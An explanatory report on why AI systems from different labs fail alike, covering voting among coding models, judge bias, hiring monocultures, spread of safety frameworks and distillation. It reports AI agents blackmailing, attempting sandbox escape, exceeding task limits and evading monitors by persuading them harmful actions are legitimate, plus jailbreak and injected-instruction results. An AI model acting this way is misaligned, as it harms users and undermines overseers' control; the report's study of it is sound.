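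Flawed rewards are a weaker explanation for the biased reasoning Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes Anthropic examined but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

Stories about AI in the training text might also give models from every lab the same tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about misbehaving AI to the pretraining text made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic likewise attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. But Mythos 5 did serious harm in 82% of hacking runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%, though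 Anthropic's models were presumably all trained on many of the same stories. The stories can't explain that difference, so later training must matter a great deal.

Some test scenarios might push any capable agent towards misbehaviour, whoever built it. The blackmail test left no harmless way to succeed, and a mistake in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. However, AISI notes that the agent sometimes did this even when its instructions were enough to solve the task as intended. Capable agents also don't always misbehave under pressure from a scenario. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6, but it never tried to leave the sandbox in tasks where Sonnet 4.6 tried 70% of the time.

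## Does using several models protect against their errors?

Using several models catches some errors that a single model would miss, but far fewer than it would if the models failed independently. In a 2026 test on computer code, a majority vote among five programs brought less than half the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. Choosing models that fail differently helps, though the gains so far are modest.

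### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on every input and uses the output that the majority produce. The method helps only if the versions fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working from the same specification and without contact with each other, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial inputs before it was tested on a million random ones. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input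 substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use multi-version programming with care and allow for dependent errors when they estimate its reliability.

The students had not copied from one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts the explanation theorists had already given, that some inputs are hard for everyone.

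Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial inputs. On the million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

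Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. The students' shared mistakes in the 1980s were also mostly geometrical. Changing the agent system gave little protection. In 87 of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, the two programs came from different systems.

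Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is still useful to someone who can't tell in advance which program is the bad one.

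### How much a vote gains

The missile program is a single task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and discarded any solution that failed three basic tests. They counted a solution as reliable if it passed every remaining test for its problem, and measured

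share of gain captured = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

A score of 1 means that voting helps as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. With five programs, voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, a score of 0.44. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. Going from three programs to five hardly changed the score.

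The choice of model mattered more than the programming language or the style of prompt:

| What varies among the five programs | Share of gain captured when it is the same for all five | Share captured when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Some combinations did much better than the average. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash captured 0.69 of the possible gain. At the other extreme, groups drawn from one pair of weak models were less reliable than their members.

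The independence baseline treats all tests of the same broad type as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from difficult tests rather than similarity between models. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest frontier models, and the newest models they tested date from around late 2025.

No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the best mixture, which combined it with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to correlated failure, but a vote can lose to its best member even without any correlation. Suppose that three models are right on 98%, 85% and 85% of problems and fail independently. The chance that at least two of them are right is

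0.98 × (1 − 0.15²) + 0.02 × 0.85² = 0.972,

or 97.2%, slightly worse than the best model alone. A company with one clearly superior model may do better to keep its answers and use the other models to flag the ones that need a second look.

Comparing programs by which tests they fail can also make them seem more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed 16 different combinations of tests, but most contained the same underlying mistake of relying on the overall size of a grid instead of checking how its cells connected.

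### When one model grades another

Many developers use a judge model to grade other models' work, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge that shares a model's mistakes will tend to mark them as correct.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the exam questions they had used to study matching errors. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

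The reason is simple arithmetic. If a judge counts an answer as right whenever it agrees with its own, then

error in the grade = share of questions both get wrong with the same answer − share only the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and accepts other models' answers when they match its own. It grades a weaker model that is right on 60%. Both are wrong on 15% of the questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the average rate that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. The judge then wrongly accepts the weaker model's answers on 9% of questions and wrongly rejects them on 5%, so the model scores 64% instead of 60%. A stronger model is right on 90% of questions, and both it and the judge are wrong on 8%. At the same 60% rate, it gains about 5 points and loses 12, so it scores about 83%. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but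 the gap between their scores is only about 19.

This is the simplest kind of judge. A judge that reads another model's reasoning might notice its own mistake, or might accept a bad argument it would not have thought of.

Goel and colleagues used a more realistic set-up. Nine judge models graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

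Every judge gave higher grades to models that resembled it more. Models that resemble a judge more also tend to be more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between resemblance and grade remained, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge, and was generally weaker for the largest judges. All nine judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current frontier models.

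Goel and colleagues compare this to human interviewers' preference for candidates like themselves. But a judge without that preference would produce the same pattern if it marked the wrong answers it shared with the other model as correct. Either way, using a judge from a different company is not enough to make the grades fair. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against questions with known answers, which would at least show how large the distortion is.

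### A better ranking that leaves every employer worse off

Sharing a tool can do harm even if the tool is more accurate than what it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, for two employers who each hire one person from the same pool.

Each employer can rank the candidates with its own human assessor or with an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. However accurate the assessors are, there is a more accurate algorithm that is each employer's best choice whatever its rival does. Yet both employers would hire better people on average if they kept their assessors than if they both used that algorithm.

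An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. A human assessor puts them in the right order 40% of the time and in a random order otherwise, while the algorithm gets the order right 43% of the time and is otherwise random. An employer can expect to hire someone worth:

| | Rival uses its assessor | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
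| Employer uses its assessor | 6.100 | 6.058 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 6.220 | 6.075 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both employers adopt it and get 6.075 each. If both had kept their assessors, they would have got 6.100 each.

The employer that hires second bears the loss from a shared ranking, because it always gets the second-ranked candidate. If it used its own assessor, it could often hire that assessor's first choice.

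The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is still better on average than its runner-up. Second, an employer who hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that common ways of modelling errors in rankings can satisfy both.

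In the example, the employers lose only about 0.4% of the value of their hires. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on such losses for any number of employers and sources of advice. When every employer has settled on its best choice given what the others do, the people hired are worth at least half of the best achievable total. The proof assumes, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. They find the result reassuring, though it still allows a large loss in the worst case.

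In both models, advice is either shared completely or fully independent. Employers who buy screening models from different AI labs get advice that is somewhere in between, and how much they gain from buying separately depends on how alike the screening models are.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Kim and colleagues simulated that intermediate case with 20 language models and real CVs. Every employer was filling the same kind of job, used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If all the employers had used one model, 75% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. If 20 employers had decided independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. With randomly chosen models, it was about 20%.

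Using different models therefore eliminated most universal rejections, but far more remained than if the models had decided independently. Some of these may be justified, because an applicant unsuited to a job should be rejected by every employer offering it. Restricting employers to the latest model from each of five companies, or to models from a single company, made universal rejection only somewhat more common.

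#### Can applicants gain from monoculture?

The simulation gives every employer a fixed number of interviews, but applicants ultimately need jobs. Peng and Garg (2023) argue in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that monoculture can be good for applicants on average. If employers have a fixed number of posts and want to fill them all, sharing an algorithm changes who gets hired and for which jobs, but not how many people find work.

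In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant who scores well on a shared algorithm gets an offer from every employer and takes the job they like best. When employers evaluate applicants independently, each applicant gets fewer offers and more often has to settle for a lower choice. But a strong applicant whom the shared algorithm scores too low gets no offers, whereas at least one of many independent employers would probably recognise their ability. For some applicants, a shared algorithm therefore raises the chance of getting their favourite job but lowers the chance of getting any job.

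In this model, employers do worse when they share an algorithm. If many of them judge applicants independently and very large errors are rare enough, they hire almost exclusively the best applicants, even though each employer's judgement is poor. The model assumes that all employers want the same qualities, so it leaves out applicants who suit one firm but not another. Peng and Garg expect that sharing an algorithm would do more harm if employers' needs differed.

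When Kim and colleagues limited the number of jobs in their simulation, the results mostly agreed with this theory. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found work got the jobs they most preferred, and employers did worst. But employers did best with the latest models, which were more alike than randomly chosen ones but also more accurate. This suggests that greater accuracy can be worth some loss of variety.

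Applying to more employers also helps less when they all use the same model. Applicants to 30 employers were about seven times as likely to find work as applicants to one if the employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if the employers shared a model. Monoculture may therefore reduce the disadvantage of people who can't send many applications.

#### Four million real applications

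In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the outcomes of about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and the company's algorithms recommended or rejected them based on the results. The algorithms were small classifiers, not language models.

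Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them. The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if the four decisions were independent at that rate, only 3% of applicants would be rejected every time. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average and found that universal rejection was more common than chance would predict, regardless of how many positions people applied to.

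They then looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which did not all use one screening service. Universal rejection was about as common in that experiment as it would be if the companies had decided independently. This supports the view that the excess came from the shared vendor, although the datasets differ in other ways. For example, the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened for jobs at many levels around the world.

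An algorithm always gives the same result on the same data, so Bommasani and colleagues could also test how applicants would have fared elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. Applicants would need to be assessed by about 25 algorithms, at jobs like those they had applied for, to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the algorithms' decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

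The algorithms also shared an input, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once took the same poor results to every employer during that time, so even quite different algorithms would have tended to agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well. The study is strong evidence that buying from one vendor makes decisions more alike, but it can't show how alike they would be if employers bought language models from different labs.

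### Choosing models that fail differently

Some groups of models gain much more from voting than others, and it would help to identify those groups before the models fail. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Ross Tieman and Evan Markou propose doing this by comparing how models compose text. Their method needs neither access to a model's internals nor questions with known answers.

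The method relies on file compression, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers are built in similar ways, a compressor can use the patterns in one to shorten the other. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed sizes of two answers and C(xy) the compressed size of both joined together. Then

compression distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y).

For example, if the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. If they compress to 550 together, they have more in common and the distance is 0.3.

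This distance also depends on the length of the answers and which characters they use. To remove those influences, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, which keeps the length and characters but destroys their order, and calculated the distance again. The part of the original distance that can't be predicted from the shuffled distance reflects how the text is put together.

They applied this to 38 models' answers to 100 of the open-ended requests used in *Artificial Hivemind*, and tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that composed their answers more differently were less likely to give the same wrong answer. After controlling for capability and for how similar the answers were in meaning, the average correlation was −0.216, which explains only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The correlation weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13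 when they used stronger embedding models to measure meaning. Versions of the measure that removed each model's general tendencies gave somewhat stronger results.

Similarity of meaning predicted shared errors less well. After Tieman and Markou controlled for capability, pairs of models whose answers differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs. This is another reason not to treat the similarity of models' poems or business ideas as a measure of shared failure.

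Even the weak correlation was useful for choosing groups. Tieman and Markou took the 200 groups that were most varied by their measure, out of all 501,942 possible groups of five models, and compared them with equally capable groups. Under majority vote, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from the other groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6. Requiring four of the five models to agree made the varied groups decline to answer more often but did not make their answers more accurate.

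Tieman and Markou compared groups only with other groups, so the best single model may still have done better. They used questions with short, definite answers, and have not tested whether the measure works for agents, which can pass on mistakes in the messages they send one another.

#### Measuring a checker on the right errors

A more direct approach is to test the particular pair of models that will work together. Ghanem proposes a simple ratio for a model that writes code and another that checks it:

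coincident-failure ratio = share of the writer's own errors that the checker misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses.

If a checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the writer's own, the ratio is 3, and the checker's performance on planted errors would greatly overstate the protection it gives. A ratio below 1 would mean that the checker is especially good at finding this writer's errors, which gives more protection than independent errors would. The planted errors need to be about as hard to find as the writer's own, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

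Ghanem argues that a checker doesn't have to be another language model. A compiler, a program that tests code automatically or a formal proof shares no training data with the model that wrote the code, so it can provide an independent check for the kinds of error it covers. This seems more promising than adding a model from another lab, at least for work that a machine can verify exactly.

These tools still check the code against a specification, which may be unclear. In the missile experiment, some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs failed because the specification allowed two methods of measuring an angle that gave different results after rounding. A proof could have confirmed that a program followed one of those methods, but someone would still have had to decide which one was intended.

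## Do safety practices spread between labs as capabilities do?

Safety practices spread between AI labs, but usually more slowly than capabilities and often in weaker form. Four rival labs had a reasoning model within six months of OpenAI's first, while Meta and xAI took more than 16 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. Labs have also adopted similar escape clauses, and distillation seems to pass on a teacher model's skills much better than its refusals.

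### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with advice from the evaluators at METR (then called ARC Evals). Anthropic promised that if tests showed a model had reached a certain dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further.

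| Company | First framework | Days after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 90 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 241 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 503 |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | 510 |

xAI released a reasoning model 160 days after o1-preview but needed 510 days to publish even a draft framework, although a policy document costs almost nothing compared with a training run. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, which was only a few months old in September 2023 and had not yet released a model.

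Government requests and deadlines explain much of the timing of labs' safety policies. Britain asked the leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI had a reason to write one regardless of what Anthropic did. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within about a week of one another, just before the Paris summit, which imitation alone would not explain.

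### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024 and last updated in December 2025, identifies nine recurring elements. They include capability thresholds, protection of model parameters against theft, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment or development, and outside oversight. Anthropic's first policy already had most of this structure.

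The frameworks' contents vary more. Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use instead of only on catastrophes, and xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely much more than the others on benchmark scores. In its August 2025 framework, for example, xAI set a limit of one in 20 on how often its model may answer restricted queries. Such a limit is easy to check, but its usefulness depends on which queries are tested.

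Later revisions have also gone in different directions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Anthropic has revised its policy most heavily, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, listed it at version 3.1 by mid-2026.

The 12 companies in METR's December 2025 comparison included no Chinese lab, although Zhipu AI and MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek had not signed them, but it produced a reasoning model within 69 days of OpenAI's. Customers notice when a lab lacks a reasoning model, but few would notice if it had no safety framework.

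### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 one safety practice, the use of embedded evaluators, spread between labs about as fast as a product feature does. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab and studies its models and safety procedures during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of having outsiders test a model shortly before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier.

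In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun doing so with a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

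OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are considerably narrower than Anthropic's. The fullest account of Anthropic's terms is a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Two of OpenAI's assessors published accounts of its terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

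| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
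| Limits on publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on unreleased models |

Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the other two assessors have different arrangements. METR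 can set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run, while Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Anthropic's terms also have a major weakness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company itself decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. METR can then only tell readers what kind of access it had and whether it thought the redactions were justified.

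#### Imitation or a common cause?

OpenAI's promise looks like imitation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made it on 12 September, and Mowshowitz describes it as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Altman also used Anthropic's phrase, "employee-like access". Two labs under the same pressure might well reach the same policy, but they would be less likely to describe it in the same words. Shared wording is therefore useful evidence of imitation, just as a chatbot's use of a rival's name is.

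There was real pressure, though. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. OpenAI presented its November programme as a way to keep the Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's promise. The idea also predated the programme, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

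Imitation therefore probably explains what OpenAI promised in September, and the Accord helps explain why it delivered something by November. OpenAI still did not match Anthropic's terms. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired in the meantime, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

Safety practices may spread between labs in a weaker form. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A six-week pilot would presumably satisfy it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

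### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Imitation can also lower standards, and several labs' safety frameworks allow for this. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI introduced a similar provision in April 2025, but promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the danger, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

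Anthropic's reasoning was that if a rival's unprotected model is already available, its own model would add little risk. This depends on whether the two models would help the same people. Suppose each model, without safeguards, would enable 10% of would-be attackers to succeed, and every attacker can try both. Then

risk added by the second model = 10% − share of attackers whom both models would help.

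Suppose a lab's model and its rival's would each help 10% of attackers. If the models' usefulness to attackers is independent, both would help 1%, so the second model adds 9 percentage points, compared with 10 if the rival did not exist. At a correlation of 0.5 it adds 4.5 points, and it adds nothing only if the two models would help exactly the same attackers. A lab that argues its model adds little risk because a rival's is already available is assuming that the two are very similar in the ways that matter to an attacker, and it ought to test that before relaxing any safeguards.

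In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models until the required safeguards were ready. Its leaders argued that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on. Under version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is ahead of other labs and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The leading American labs are nearly level, so Anthropic could go a long time without meeting the first condition.

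A lab may be more likely to keep a conditional promise than one that would weaken its competitive position, and conditional promises could support mutual restraint if they worked in both directions. Version 3 contains a commitment of that kind, to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts. But the clauses from 2024 and 2025 permit a lab to do less when a rival does less, without requiring it to do more when a rival does more.

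### Do copied frameworks have the same gaps?

When labs copy one list of dangers to test for, they all fail to test for anything missing from it. Suppose four labs draw up lists independently, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. The chance that all four overlook it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If three of them copy the first lab's list instead, the chance is 20%.

If the four labs draw up separate lists and then pool them, each lab overlooks the danger only 0.16% of the time. Pooling therefore protects each lab's own customers far better than working alone does, while copying protects them no better. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic made a similar point when it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, saying that one team working alone can't think of every useful test.

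The late testing that Apollo Research criticises is a gap of this sort, because outside evaluators used it at many labs. It misses dangers that arise while a lab uses a model internally, and it provides little evidence about whether the lab's monitoring works. The frameworks are not to blame for all of this, since METR's comparison finds that they generally call for tests during training as well as before and after release. Labs seem to have copied that requirement more readily than the practice of giving outsiders access early enough to help meet it.

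春夏冬 describes a more specific example from METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It did not think the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had judged whether models could evade its internal monitoring by using a benchmark of their ability to hide their actions. METR found that the benchmark left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models have since used such tactics in real incidents. A rival that had adopted the same benchmark would have been falsely reassured too.

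The evaluators could also become a common weakness, as the security-testing contractor Irregular did during the 2026 break-ins. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it publishes example frameworks for other labs to adapt. If its methods miss a problem, the outside reviews of several labs may all miss it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent nor well staffed enough to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. These ties are a reason to want several evaluators, but a weaker reason to object to METR's work, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic's methods while Anthropic had the right to veto the review.

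A shared evaluator can in principle pass lessons between labs, but confidentiality limits this. Anthropic's agreement isolates the embedded METR team from METR's other staff. This stops trade secrets from reaching OpenAI, but it could also delay news of a flaw in a monitoring system that both companies use.

### What distillation carries

When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude, it warned that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. One reason to expect this is that the labs asked Claude mostly about coding, reasoning and software tools, so the answers they collected would have contained few refusals for their models to learn from.

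Distillation can pass on a kind of restraint if the student model's developer wants it and uses prompts that elicit it from the teacher model. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models gives some support to Anthropic's warning. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

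These results show that R1-0528 had weak safeguards, but they do not show that distillation caused the weakness. CAISI had no version of the model trained without outputs from American models to compare it with, and a lab that did little safety training would get much the same result however it obtained its data. Labs not accused of distillation also have models with weak defences. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as easy to attack as Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. CAISI's later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 focused on capabilities, so it does not establish whether distillation weakens safeguards in newer models.

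Experiments that compare a model before and after distillation are more informative. In the Chinese-language test described earlier, models distilled from R1 became only slightly worse at identifying risky content, and extra safety training more than made up the loss, although R1's own safeguards were fairly weak.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is the most direct test, because the researchers deliberately tried to transfer refusals from one model to others. They trained three small open models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages. All three became easier to jailbreak on a separate test, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing o1-mini's borderline refusals from the training data reduced the harm, and in some cases made the models safer than they were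 before training.

A student model apparently doesn't learn which requests its teacher would refuse just from training on the teacher's refusals. The models were small and the researchers trained only an add-on to each, so a large lab might do better. Still, Anthropic's warning seems right about what happens by default, though wrong if taken to mean that a distilled model can't be made safe. Whether a distilled model has safeguards depends mostly on what its developer does after distillation.

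### What slows the spread

Labs keep safety information secret partly because rivals could use it to improve their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The threat of imitation therefore makes it harder for other labs, and everyone else, to learn how serious a risk is.

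The confidential version of Anthropic's August risk report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitors had responded. After seeing these examples, METR concluded that two ways of sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. A rival that copied the monitoring based on the public report would have overestimated how well it worked.

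Safety work also takes money and staff time, which a lab can't avoid by reading another lab's paper. For a trial review of one part of an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave the biosecurity group SecureBio 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation and related work. Smaller labs could not spend nearly that much. Anthropic would like a pooled fund or governments to pay for evaluators in the long run, but neither arrangement exists yet.

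Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

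The law allows a lab to read a rival's published framework and decide on its own to adopt the same rule. An agreement between two labs that neither will release a model until both have met the rule is legally much riskier, since it could delay products that customers want. Imitation is therefore the legally safer way for a safety practice to spread, but it doesn't assure a lab that its rivals will also accept a burdensome safeguard, which may be what the lab most wants to know before accepting one itself.

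### What speeds it up

A law can provide that assurance because it binds every lab at once. California passed one in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a practice Anthropic had introduced voluntarily two years earlier. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also calls for a framework, though companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

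Labs also exchange some safety information directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information carries less antitrust risk than jointly promising to hold back a model, because each lab still decides for itself what to do about a flaw. It is also more like combining the labs' separate lists of dangers than having every lab copy the same list. But Chinese labs don't belong to the Forum, so a warning shared there may not reach DeepSeek or Moonshot, even if their models have the same flaw.

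## Does likeness between labs raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

Likeness between labs lowers the risk of catastrophe if one dangerous failure is enough to cause one, and raises it if other labs' systems could have contained that failure. Copying can also make every lab more careful or less careful, which may matter more than how alike the labs are.

### Four labs with a 10% chance of failure

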